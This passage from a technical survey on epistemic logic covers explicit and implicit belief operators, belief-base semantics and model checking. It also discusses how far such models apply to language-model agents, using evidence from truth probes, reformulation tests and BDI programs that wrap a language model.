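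The test also does not fit logics in which the agent can validly know a statement that is not itself valid. In KD45, a common logic of belief, it is valid that the agent believes "if I believe p, then p", but that statement is not valid, because the agent may be mistaken about p. For such logics, Artemov and Kuznets suggest borrowing the proofs from a corresponding logic of knowledge.

The mismatch is greater for rule-based programs. In Jago's logic for the shop program, the statement that the program believes the rule about big spenders is valid, but the rule itself is a business policy with no logical proof. The statement that the delivery robot believes the lift is out of order is not even valid, since it is true only in some states. To find out whether the robot will conclude in time that the customer needs a message, a verifier still has to count the robot's own cycles.

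## Can one model represent both stored beliefs and their consequences?

Suppose the delivery robot already stores p → q and q → r, and has just learned that the lift is out of order (p). A verifier can count cycles to find out when r, the formula that triggers a message to the customer, will enter the robot's belief base. But r follows from the robot's beliefs as soon as it learns p, and a requirement may concern that fact instead, or the delay before r is stored. Several logicians have therefore built models with two operators. Below, Eφ means that the agent explicitly believes φ, and Iφ means that it implicitly believes φ.

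### Awareness as a filter

Levesque's 1984 logic has operators for both explicit and implicit belief. He evaluated implicit belief in ordinary possible worlds but explicit belief in "situations", where a sentence may be true, false, both or neither. An agent can then explicitly believe p and p → q without explicitly believing q, because it may consider a situation in which p is both true and false and q is not true. In that situation, p → q is true because p is false. However, Lorini points out in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) that explicit belief in this logic is closed under conjunction. An agent that explicitly believes p and q separately also explicitly believes p ∧ q, even if its program has never joined them.

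Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern took a different route in the late 1980s. Their awareness logic keeps ordinary worlds and adds, for each state, a set of formulas that the agent is aware of:

Eφ is true if and only if Iφ is true and the agent is aware of φ.

Implicit belief keeps all its closure properties. The closure properties of explicit belief depend on which sets of formulas the verifier allows the robot to be aware of. If the verifier doesn't restrict these sets, every closure property can fail. The robot may be aware of p and p → q but not of q, or of p → q but not of the equivalent ¬q → ¬p. It may also be aware of no tautologies.

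Economists usually prefer a stricter version, in which an agent is aware of a formula exactly when it is aware of every atomic sentence in it. This restores much of the closure, because an agent that is aware of p → q must be aware of q, so Ep and E(p → q) again imply Eq. On this version the delivery robot explicitly believes r from the start, which is wrong for a program that still needs two inferences to derive r.

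Fagin and Halpern also proposed a logic of "local reasoning", in which an agent has several frames of mind, each with its own set of worlds. The agent explicitly believes whatever is true in every world of at least one frame. A controller with two disagreeing sensors can believe *warm* in one frame and ¬*warm* in another without believing *warm* ∧ ¬*warm*. But the controller also believes every tautology and everything that follows from any single belief.

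| Kind of belief | All tautologies | Closed under implication | Closed under equivalence | Closed under conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit belief | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Levesque's explicit belief | no | no | no | yes |
| Awareness of any set of formulas | no | no | no | no |
| Awareness based on vocabulary | only in its vocabulary | yes | only in its vocabulary | yes |
| Frames of mind | yes | no | yes | no |
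| Membership in a belief base | no | no | no | no |

### Computing the possible states from the base

In awareness logic, the verifier supplies both the worlds and the awareness sets, and neither has to come from the program. In *In Praise of Belief Bases*, Lorini (2018) objects, as Wooldridge and van der Hoek had, that possible-worlds models do not explain where an agent's alternatives come from. Lorini instead starts with the belief bases and computes the alternatives from them.

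A state S in this semantics consists of a belief base for each agent and a list of the atomic sentences that are true in the environment. A base may contain atomic sentences, their combinations with "not" and "and", and formulas about what other agents store. A model also has a context U, which is a set of states. The definitions are then:

- Eᵢα is true in S if and only if α is a member of agent i's belief base in S.
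- A state S′ is possible for agent i in S if and only if every formula in i's belief base in S is true in S′.
- Iᵢφ is true in S if and only if φ is true in every state in U that is possible for i in S.

The context represents the agents' common ground, the information they all take for granted. In *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (2019), Lorini describes an agent's belief base as private information and the common ground as public. The agent implicitly believes what follows from the two together.

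For the delivery robot, let U contain all states. A state is possible for the robot only if p, p → q and q → r are true in it, so q and r are also true in it. So Ir is true, although Er is false. If the robot applies modus ponens and stores q, Eq becomes true, but the possible states stay the same because q was already true in all of them. Valid inference therefore adds explicit beliefs without changing implicit ones. The robot's implicit beliefs change only if its base gains new information or loses some.

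Lorini's own example has two agents. Translated to robots, p again means that the lift is out of order and q that parcels cannot arrive today. Robot 1 stores p and E₂p, robot 2 stores only p, and p → q belongs to the common ground. Both robots implicitly believe q, although neither stores it. Robot 1 also implicitly believes that robot 2 implicitly believes q:

1. In every state that is possible for robot 1, E₂p is true, so robot 2 has p in its base.
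2. In every state that is possible for robot 2 from there, p is therefore true.
3. All these states belong to U, so p → q is true in them, and so is q.

The reverse does not hold. Robot 2 stores nothing about robot 1, so it considers possible some states in which robot 1's base is empty, and in those states robot 1 has no reason to believe q.

### What connects the two operators

Lorini gives a complete set of axioms for this logic. Implicit belief obeys the usual laws, including closure under implication, and a single axiom links it to explicit belief:

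Eᵢα → Iᵢα

This is the containment assumption used earlier, so if a verifier replaces E with I and the runs stay unchanged, the same verdicts are reliable. Explicit belief has no laws of its own. Deciding whether a formula of this logic can be true is PSPACE-complete, which Lorini shows by translating the logic into awareness logic.

Lorini (2019) proves that, for formulas without the explicit-belief operator, belief-base models and standard possible-worlds models have exactly the same valid formulas. Using belief bases therefore keeps all of the standard possible-worlds logic.

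The 2018 version requires every agent to consider at least one state possible, so it cannot represent a controller that stores both *warm* and ¬*warm*. In later versions, which drop this requirement, the controller implicitly believes every formula, including *smoke*, but explicitly believes only the two it stores. The extra implicit beliefs are harmless as long as the verifier models the controller's tests with E.

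### Implicit belief and knowledge

The operator I can differ from the knowledge operator K of interpreted systems, because implicit belief depends on the meaning of the stored formulas and knowledge depends on how the whole system runs. For example, the process j described earlier knows from silence that a distant source holds the value 1. But its belief base contains no formula about the source, so states in which the value is 0 are possible for j, and j does not implicitly believe that the value is 1.

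De Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)*, mention an extra condition that makes agents introspective. Under the basic definition, a robot that stores only p implicitly believes p, but it doesn't implicitly believe that it implicitly believes p, because its own belief base is empty in some of the states it considers possible. The extra condition counts S′ as possible for agent i in S only if i has the same belief base in both states.

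Suppose that U also contains exactly the reachable states of the system, and that every stored formula is true in those states. The states that are possible for agent i are then the reachable states in which it has the same base. If the base records everything in the agent's local state, this is the definition of K. Process j, whose base records the time and any messages received, then implicitly believes that the value is 1. One model can therefore represent both the stored beliefs of an agent program and the knowledge used by protocol designers, provided that the verifier chooses U in this way.

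The verifier has to choose U carefully, because if it leaves out too many states, the agent will implicitly believe things that its data do not support, as the robot that misses its charger does. The mistake can no longer alter E, though, since explicit belief doesn't depend on U.

### Awareness without an awareness set

Lorini and Song, in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, compute awareness from the belief base too. An agent is aware of an atomic sentence if that sentence occurs somewhere in its base, and of a complex formula if it is aware of every atomic sentence in it. The delivery robot is aware of p, q and r. With s for "the stairs are clear", which no stored formula mentions, the results are as follows:

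| Formula | Stored | Implicit and in the robot's vocabulary | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | yes |
| r | no | yes | yes |
| ¬q → ¬p | no | yes | yes |
| p ∨ s | no | no | yes |
| s | no | no | no |

The third column is what vocabulary-based awareness logic calls explicit belief. Lorini and Song argue that this is a different attitude from having a formula in the base. Stored formulas approximate what is active in an agent's working memory, while the third column contains the consequences that are relevant to it. If a robot stores p but not the trivially equivalent p ∧ p, it has p ∧ p only as a relevant consequence.

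The vocabulary condition helps a verifier cut irrelevant formulas such as p ∨ s from a report. It doesn't model limited reasoning, because every propositional theorem that uses only p, q and r satisfies it, however hard the theorem is to prove.

Philosophers have proposed a similar condition based on subject matter. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, count an agent as ignorant of whether φ is true if it considers both answers possible or does not grasp the topic of φ. For example, William III of England could judge whether England could avoid a war with France, but he could not consider whether it could avoid a nuclear war with France.

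### A model checker for belief bases

An ordinary model checker for knowledge needs a model of all the alternatives, and there may be far too many to list. In a card game from De Lima and colleagues' 2024 paper, four players each hold five cards from a deck of 50, so there are about 5.5 × 10²³ possible deals. A belief base can instead use a few formulas to describe what a player has seen.

De Lima, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2023), in *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)*, built a tool that works directly from such descriptions. The user supplies the current state, a formula to check, and, for each agent, a finite list of formulas that its base might contain. The context U consists of all states that these lists allow, but the tool never writes them out.

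The basic algorithm evaluates Iᵢφ by going through the candidate states one at a time. If a state makes every formula in agent i's base true, the algorithm evaluates φ there, and it stops and returns "no" if φ is false. It can discard each state before generating the next, so it needs to store only one state per level of nested belief operators. It therefore uses memory polynomial in the size of the input, though it may take exponential time. The problem is PSPACE-complete. Checking an ordinary possible-worlds model takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but the model may be exponentially larger than the belief bases.

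The implemented tool translates the problem into a quantified Boolean formula, which is a propositional formula with "for all" and "there exists" applied to truth values. For the delivery robot, let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be true if the robot stores p, p → q and q → r respectively, and let p′, q′ and r′ be the truth values in a candidate state. Then Ir becomes:

∀p′ ∀q′ ∀r′ [((e₁ → p′) ∧ (e₂ → (p′ → q′)) ∧ (e₃ → (q′ → r′))) → r′]

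The part before the last arrow means that the candidate state is possible for the robot. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are all true, r′ must be true, so the formula holds. If the robot does not store p, setting p′, q′ and r′ to false gives a counterexample. The full translation also includes variables for the belief bases in the candidate state, which make no difference here. Each further level of nesting adds a new set of variables. The tool converts the result into a binary decision diagram, the data structure that MCMAS uses for sets of states.

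### Who voted for whom?

De Lima and colleagues tested the tool on the case of a committee that selects job candidates for interview. Each member votes for exactly one candidate and may not vote for a co-author. A candidate with at least one vote gets an interview. Votes are secret, but the members know the results.

In the smallest case there are three members and three candidates, and each member has written a paper with the candidate of the same number. Member 1 votes for candidate 2, member 2 for candidate 3, and member 3 for candidate 2. Each member stores the rules, the results and their own vote. Nobody stores anyone else's vote, but the members can work out most of them:

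1. Candidate 1 did not get an interview, so nobody voted for candidate 1.
2. Member 2 could not vote for candidate 2, a co-author, and must have voted for candidate 3.
3. Member 3 could not vote for candidate 3 and must have voted for candidate 2.
4. Member 1 could have voted for either candidate 2 or candidate 3.

Member 1 therefore implicitly believes the complete list of votes, and the other two implicitly believe all of it except member 1's vote. The tool also confirms the stronger claim that each member "only believes" this information. An agent "only believes" φ if φ is true in every state possible for the agent and false in all others, so φ sums up everything the agent's information implies.

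In a harder version, member 1 also stores that member 2 stores the rules and the results. Member 1 then implicitly believes that member 2 has worked out the votes of members 2 and 3. But member 1 does not implicitly believe that this is all member 2 believes, since member 2 might have stored something else, such as a rumour about member 1's vote.

De Lima and colleagues ran both versions on a laptop:

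| Members | States, first version | Time | States, harder version | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2³⁰⁹ | 0.076 s | 2⁴⁰⁸ | 0.081 s |
| 5 | 2¹²⁴⁵ | 0.026 s | 2¹⁵⁵⁰ | 0.334 s |
| 7 | 2³²¹³ | 0.066 s | 2³⁸⁹² | 17.6 s |
| 8 | 2⁴⁷⁰⁴ | 0.101 s | 2⁵⁶⁴⁸ | 90.8 s |
| 10 | 2⁸⁹⁴⁰ | 0.248 s | 2¹⁰⁶⁰⁰ | no result |

The translation does speed up checking, since a naive search through the states could not solve even the smallest case within ten minutes. But the times for larger committees make the tool look faster than it is. The formula is true only for three members, and the tool can refute it for a larger committee by finding just one state that violates it. This is why five members took less time than three in the first version. The experiment doesn't show how long the tool would take to confirm a true formula about ten members.

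The tool also examines only a single moment. Its language has no "always" or "eventually", so a verifier cannot give it an agent program and ask what the agent will come to believe. De Lima and colleagues partly address this with an operator for an agent privately adding a formula to its belief base. If members 2 and 3 each learn member 1's vote in this way, all three end up with the same beliefs about the votes. The problem remains in PSPACE with this operator.

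### Desires and strengths of belief

The 2024 framework adds goals by encoding them as beliefs. Each agent i has two atomic sentences, *goodᵢ* for "i gets a reward" and *badᵢ* for "i gets a punishment". An agent desires α if its belief base contains α → *goodᵢ*. A state attracts the agent if at least one of the agent's desires is true there, and repels it if something the agent wants to avoid is true there. De Lima and colleagues acknowledge that reducing desires to beliefs is controversial among philosophers.

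Suppose a robot stores *delivered* → *good* and *lift* → *delivered*, where *lift* means that it takes the lift. It is "realistically attracted" to taking the lift, because it delivers the parcel in every state that it considers possible and in which it takes the lift. It is not "completely attracted" to taking the lift, because it would then have to deliver the parcel in every state in U where it takes the lift, and U may include states in which it takes the lift and delivers nothing. If the robot also stores *delivered* → *worn*, it isn't attracted to having worn wheels, since its wheels may be worn in a state where it delivers nothing. The framework thus avoids at least this case of the side-effect problem.

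Requiring truth in all possible states also causes a problem for realistic attraction. If the robot implicitly believes φ, no state in which φ is false is possible for it. The robot is then both realistically attracted to ¬φ and realistically repelled by it, because no possible state can be a counterexample to either. A verifier who uses realistic attraction to test what the robot is trying to achieve should also require that the robot considers the outcome possible.

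*Graded Distributed Belief*, the 2025 extension, gives every stored formula a whole-number strength. When agents pool their bases, the strengths add up. A group implicitly believes φ with degree at least k if φ still follows after removing any formulas whose strengths total k or less.

The paper's example is a committee that funds a project if and only if its idea is innovative and its team is strong. Suppose all four members believe this rule with strength 3. Ann believes with strength 4 that the idea is innovative, and Bob believes with strength 2 that the team is strong. Cath believes with strength 1 that the idea is not innovative, and John believes with strength 2 that the team is not strong.

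Together, Ann and Bob believe with degree 1 that the project should get funding, because removing Bob's belief, which has strength 2, would break their argument. Cath and John believe the opposite with degree 2. Either of their objections is enough to support that conclusion, so one would have to remove both, with a total strength of 3, to break their argument. The pooled beliefs of all four are inconsistent. To restore consistency while removing the least total strength, one would remove Cath's belief and one of the two beliefs about the team, so the group's disagreement has strength 3.

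The same idea lets the controller with two sensors avoid explosion. Suppose it stores *warm* with strength 3 and ¬*warm* with strength 1. At degree 0, it believes every formula. At degree 1, it believes *warm* but not ¬*warm*, because it may disregard the weaker reading. The verifier must justify these strengths, for example from the sensors' error rates.

### Lists, awareness, algorithms and impossible worlds

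The models so far obtain explicit belief by listing or filtering formulas. Impossible-worlds models change the worlds instead. An agent may consider possible a world that breaks the laws of logic, where p and ¬p may both be true, or neither. The true formulas at such a world are whichever ones the verifier lists. The agent knows what is true at every world it considers, ordinary or impossible, so it doesn't know a tautology that is false at one of them.

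Halpern and Pucella compare this approach with awareness, algorithmic knowledge and plain lists of known formulas. In one sense all four are equally expressive. For any finite set of formulas, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those formulas. In the impossible-worlds model, the agent considers a single impossible world, at which exactly those formulas are true. In the awareness model, the agent considers no worlds, so every formula is vacuously true at all the worlds it considers, and the awareness set alone determines what it knows.

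That last model is a technical trick, and it stops working if the agent has to consider at least one ordinary world. An agent in an awareness or impossible-worlds model then cannot know both *warm* and ¬*warm*, since no ordinary world makes both true. Lists and algorithms do not refer to worlds, so they can still represent an agent that knows both.

Awareness models and impossible-worlds models differ more when probabilities are added. Probabilities must be assigned to worlds, so the agent has to consider at least one. In an awareness model all the worlds are ordinary, so logically equivalent formulas have the same probability, even if the agent does not know they are equivalent, and the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to 1. In an impossible-worlds model, equivalent formulas can have different probabilities, and those of φ and ¬φ can add up to more or less than 1. The only general constraint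 is that each probability lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose Alice has no idea whether a large number n is prime. If it is prime, it is prime in every ordinary world, so a model with only ordinary worlds gives "n is prime" a probability of 1. That is the correct objective probability, but it doesn't describe Alice's uncertainty. If the model also includes impossible worlds, she can give half the weight to a world in which n is prime and half to one in which it is not, although arithmetic rules out one of them.

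Halpern and Pucella advise choosing a model according to why the agent falls short of omniscience:

| Reason | Suggested model | What the verifier must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a concept | Awareness based on vocabulary | The atomic sentences that it lacks |
| It uses a known algorithm | Algorithmic knowledge | The algorithm |
| It computes in an unknown way, or the details do not matter | Awareness or a list of formulas | The formulas that it may have worked out |
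| It has an inaccurate picture of the situation | Impossible worlds | The impossible worlds that it fails to rule out |

The last row is the hardest to put into practice because there is usually no obvious set of impossible worlds to use. Halpern and Pucella suggest generating worlds from a rough description and removing those that fail a simple test. If Alice cares about k numbers, the description gives 2ᵏ worlds, one for each way of labelling the numbers prime or composite. A simple test can establish that 3 is prime but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. As Alice computes more, she can use a stronger test, which leaves fewer worlds.

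Their method can also represent a flawed set of rules. Suppose a database permits female students to play sports but forbids female faculty from playing. If a woman is both a student and a faculty member, building worlds by applying each rule separately will produce a world in which she both may and may not play. That world is impossible, but the user who wrote the rules may not have noticed the conflict.

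One approach to representing belief is to list the formulas an agent believes. Halpern and Pucella consider this uninformative unless the modeller can explain where the list comes from. An agent program with a belief base fits this approach, and the modeller can easily explain the list because the program stores it in memory.

### Choosing an operator for each requirement

A model with both operators removes one reason for the dispute. Er can be false while Ir is true, so the verifier no longer has to decide whether belief is "really" closed under consequence. But a designer's requirement probably just uses the word "believes", and someone still has to translate that word into the model's operators.

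The choice can decide the verdict. Take the robot on the wet floor, which sucks up water before it has derived *hazard1*. There are two ways to write a safety requirement about its beliefs:

- The robot never sucks while E(*hazard1*) is true. The program passes, because *hazard1* enters its base only after it has sucked.
- The robot never sucks while I(*hazard1*) is true. The program fails at its first action.

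The designer needs the requirement with I, because the complaint is that the robot ignored information it already had. With two operators, the verifier can use E to work out what the robot does and I to judge that behavior, whereas the earlier closed model used closure for both.

The right operator for the message to the customer is E, because the program acts only on a stored r. A designer can also require that whenever Ir is true, Er eventually becomes true. This means that the robot draws the conclusion it needs, which neither operator can express alone. The designer has to name the conclusions that matter, because the robot implicitly believes infinitely many formulas and cannot store them all. Checking the requirement also takes a logic with both belief operators and time, such as a combination of Lorini's semantics with a model of the program's steps.

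The two-operator approach therefore moves most of the dispute from the theory of belief to the wording of each requirement. This is an improvement because designers can usually tell whether a requirement concerns what the program will act on or what its information supports. If they get this wrong, a model checker will not detect the mistake, because it only checks whether the formula they wrote holds in the model.

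## Can either kind of model be applied to agents built on language models?

A verifier can check whether a BDI program explicitly believes *hazard1* by looking in its belief base, but a language model has no belief base. It uses billions of learned numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, from the text so far. Developers turn such a model into an agent by running it in a loop, where it repeatedly receives a description of the situation and generates text that sets out some reasoning and names an action. Nothing in the weights or the text is marked as a belief, so the verifier has to choose what counts as one.

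The external definition of knowledge seems to avoid this choice, because it requires only a local state and a set of runs. The local state could be the weights together with the text so far. But if every city has the same location in every run, every language model counts as knowing where all the cities are, just as the chess program counts as knowing whether White can force a win. The definition is informative only for facts that differ between runs, such as whether a customer has paid.

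### Where to look for a belief

The simplest way to attribute beliefs to a language model is to ask it whether p is true and count "yes" as belief in p. But the answer can change with the wording of the question. It can also change when the same question is repeated, because programs usually pick each word at random according to the model's probabilities. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) therefore treats a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability.

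Another choice is the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but this can lag behind the model's internal state. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a model's final answer from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They also had a second language model check whether the reasoning so far had reached an answer. On fairly easy multiple-choice questions, the classifier could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS long before the second model could find them in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the two methods improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. A verifier who counted written steps, as one counts the cycles of a rule-based program, would therefore date some beliefs too late.

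The verifier can also read beliefs directly from the activations with a truth probe, a small classifier trained on statements labelled true or false. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared such probes with the models' own answers on negated statements about geography, such as "Paris is not in Japan". The table gives each method's sensitivity (d′). Zero means the method cannot tell true statements from false ones, a negative value means it tends to rank false statements above true ones, and 4.54 is the maximum for this test. Fine-tuning here means further training on example dialogues.

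| Source of the belief | OLMo 2, before fine-tuning | OLMo 2, after | Apertus, before | Apertus, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Probe trained on simple statements | −1.28 | 0.69 | −1.43 | 3.05 |
| The model's answers | 0.80 | 3.36 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

Before fine-tuning, each model has three different belief sets, depending on whether beliefs are read from a probe trained on negated statements, a probe trained on simple statements, or the model's answers. The probe trained on negated statements separates true from false perfectly. The probe trained on simple statements responds to whether the city is in the country, regardless of the "not", so it tends to classify "Paris is not in France" as true. Both models judge simple statements almost perfectly but answer "False" to almost every negated one, so they typically answer "False"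 to both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan".

Fine-tuning brought the answers much closer to the better probe. The fine-tuning data for both models contained thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock did not establish that these requests caused the improvement. Fine-tuning also does not always help. A third model, OLMo 3, answered the negated statements perfectly before fine-tuning but fell to 3.77 afterward.

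A model may not use a truth that can be decoded from its activations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that an internal state needs more than coherence to count as a belief, and also considers accuracy and use. In the two models before fine-tuning, the signal is perfectly decodable but does badly on use, because the models' answers mostly do not depend on it.

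Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead infer a model's beliefs from its behavior, much as Dennett does. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and used 16 different prompts for each case. In some prompts they asked for a probability, and in others for a decision or a bet. They inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly in about 80 to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

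This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for the most capable models, but each case concerns only one unknown fact, so the results don't show whether a model that believes p and p → q also believes q. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief changes as it reasons, so a verifier may have to ascribe beliefs to a particular conversation rather than to the model in general.

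### Do the answers respect logical equivalence?

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested closure under equivalence directly. They wrote 350 families of five questions, each consisting of a base question and four reformulations. One base question states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the conditional with "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Another asks whether it is *not* the case that the ground is *not* wet. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". These are the results from April 2026 for three of the models:

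| Model | Base question right | All five questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

In 38.6% of the families, GPT-5.4-mini answered the base question correctly but got at least one reformulation wrong. Changes in wording alone were not the main cause. The model got both versions right 98.7% of the time when the reformulation only put the question in the passive voice, but 72.4% of the time when it used the contrapositive (¬q → ¬p in place of p → q).

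More reasoning did not always bring the answers closer to closure. High reasoning effort raised the share of families GPT-5.4 got right from 50% to 94% on nested negations, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions with "all" and "some". On those questions, it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250.

These errors matter to a verifier in different ways. A language model that answers "cannot be determined" resembles a program that has not derived a formula, which a belief-base model can represent. If the language model answers "yes" to p and "no" to ¬¬p, it has contradicted itself, and every formula follows from its answers in classical logic.

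Newer models can do very well on tests of this kind. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested whether models can follow a specified meaning of "not" in logic programs. Under one of the four meanings, "not p" is true when the attempt to prove p fails, much like the closed-world assumption. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on all four.

### Do the internal signals respect logic?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained truth probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. A probe counted as working if it ranked a random true statement above a random false one more than half the time. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and"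 or "or". Closure requires the right result every time, so these successes show only that the signal carries some information about compound statements.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard. For 12 models, they used probes to estimate the probabilities that a statement P, a statement x and the conditional "Given x, P" are each true, false or neither. In the logic they use, the conditional is true only if P is true, so it cannot be more probable than P. At most 0.21% of the pairs they measured met this and three similar conditions exactly. Most were close, however, and making the probabilities coherent typically required an adjustment of 1.5 percentage points for statements about cities and 6.2 for word definitions.

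Even if a model's probabilities were perfectly coherent, its beliefs might not be closed under conjunction, just as the pilot's were not. Checking statements in pairs can also miss contradictions, because any two of p, p → q and ¬q are consistent but all three together are not.

### Does a model accept the steps of its own proofs?

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) compares the steps models write in proofs with their answers when asked about a single step. Each model had to write proofs for 300 problems in propositional logic, in a notation that a computer can check. A step such as "q from p₁, p₂" commits the model to the claim that q follows from p₁ and p₂. In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15". When asked separately whether this inference was valid, it answered no and gave the obvious counterexample.

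The researchers took one faulty step from each proof that contained such an error and asked the model that had written the proof whether the step's conclusion followed. Each of the nine leading models they tested rejected every faulty step it was shown. The share of proofs with a conflict ranged from 58 out of 300 (19%) for GPT-5.2 to 161 out of 300 (54%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou convert this share, x, into an "epistemic stability index":

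1 − log(1 + 5x) / log 6

The index is 1 if no proof conflicts with the model's separate judgments and 0 if all do. GPT-5.2 scores 0.62, which the paper interprets as a nearly 40% chance that a random proof conflicts with those judgments. This is a mistake, because the index uses a logarithm to exaggerate small shares, and the measured share of conflicting proofs is 19%. The true share could be higher, because the model was asked only about faulty steps and might also reject some of its valid ones.

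These errors create a problem for both kinds of model. The rule-based programs described earlier may be slow to draw a conclusion, but they derive only what their rules allow, so a verifier could cover the robot on the wet floor by including both results of its test for *hazard1*. A language model can also add a conclusion that does not follow from anything it has accepted, so neither the closure of its premises nor a list of inference rules limits what it may assert next.

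A possible-worlds model can still supply the correct answers for a test. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) gave language models 1,400 ten-person puzzles like the muddy children puzzle. A solver eliminated possible worlds to work out what one of the ten would know, and the language model had to give that person's answer. Most language models did well when everyone could see everyone else, even in unfamiliar stories. Their accuracy fell sharply when each person could see only a random selection of the others, although eliminating worlds solves both versions. The solver's model is therefore a poor guide to what a language model will say, even though it shows what the information supports.

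### Testing samples and proving properties

*VReAct* (2026) notes that work on language-model agents uses the word "verification" for everything from self-critique to formal proof. The measurements above are tests on samples. Even if a model answered all 350 of Gu and Chen's families correctly, and those families were a random sample of the ones that arise in use, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 350, or 0.9%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. By contrast, the proof about the vacuum cleaner covers every completed run of three cycles, given its assumptions about the actions.

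A model checker cannot try every input to a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 pieces. The tool for belief bases handled even more states, but only because a few short formulas described them all. A language model's billions of learned weights have no such short description.

A more modest option is to check each plan the language model writes before the agent carries it out. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, plans of 5 to 30 actions are manageable for current verifiers, but plans of 50 to 500 or more are out of reach. A successful check of one plan establishes nothing about the next one the model will write.

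### Putting a BDI program in charge

The verifier can also leave the language model unverified and limit what the model can do. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a design in which a generative model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but the surrounding agent program applies explicit rules to determine whether to adopt them. If that program is a BDI program, its beliefs are again the entries in its belief base.

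Suppose the delivery robot receives messages from the building's staff in ordinary English. Its program uses a language model to check whether each message reports that the lift is out of order. The program accepts only the replies *lift_out*, *lift_ok* and *unclear*, and treats anything else as *unclear*. It stores *lift_out* when that is the reply and deletes it when the reply is *lift_ok*. The verifier lets the language model give any of the three replies at every call, and a model checker explores all the resulting runs. A requirement that holds on all of them holds whichever language model the designer installs, even one that replies at random.

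| Requirement | Can a proof about the BDI program establish it? |
|---|---|
| The robot never takes the lift while it believes the lift is out of order | yes |
| The robot believes the lift is out of order whenever a message reports this | no, because the language model may misread the message |
| The robot never takes a lift that is out of order | no, for the same reason |
| The robot eventually delivers the parcel by lift | only by assuming that the language model eventually replies *lift_ok* |

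*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) draws a similar boundary for robots. AJPF can verify the decisions of a Gwendolen program by checking the same code that the robot will run. It can check, for example, whether the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location, but a proof of this does not show that the robot is actually there.

Developers have started to connect language models to agent programs, and what can be proved about the resulting agent depends on how the two are connected. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) adds language model calls to ASTRA, an established toolkit for programming agents, and reports that there has been little work of this kind. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) discusses adding a language model to Lilobot, a BDI program that plays a child in training for helpline counsellors. Lilobot matches each message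 from the trainee to an intent on a fixed list, and the intent changes the virtual child's beliefs. A language model could help with messages that the list does not cover. A proof about the BDI program would still cover how Lilobot selects its response if the model only chose an intent, but it would not cover what the virtual child says if the model wrote the response itself.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which uses a neural network further inside the agent program. Developers write plans in a restricted form of English, and the network decides whether the agent's current beliefs entail a plan's condition. AJPF uses this kind of check to determine what an agent believes, so if AJPF were used to verify NatBDI, its belief operator would depend on an unverified network. The verifier could allow either result for every check, but then in some run a robot that stores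 "the lift is broken" would fail to conclude that the lift is out of order, and would take it.
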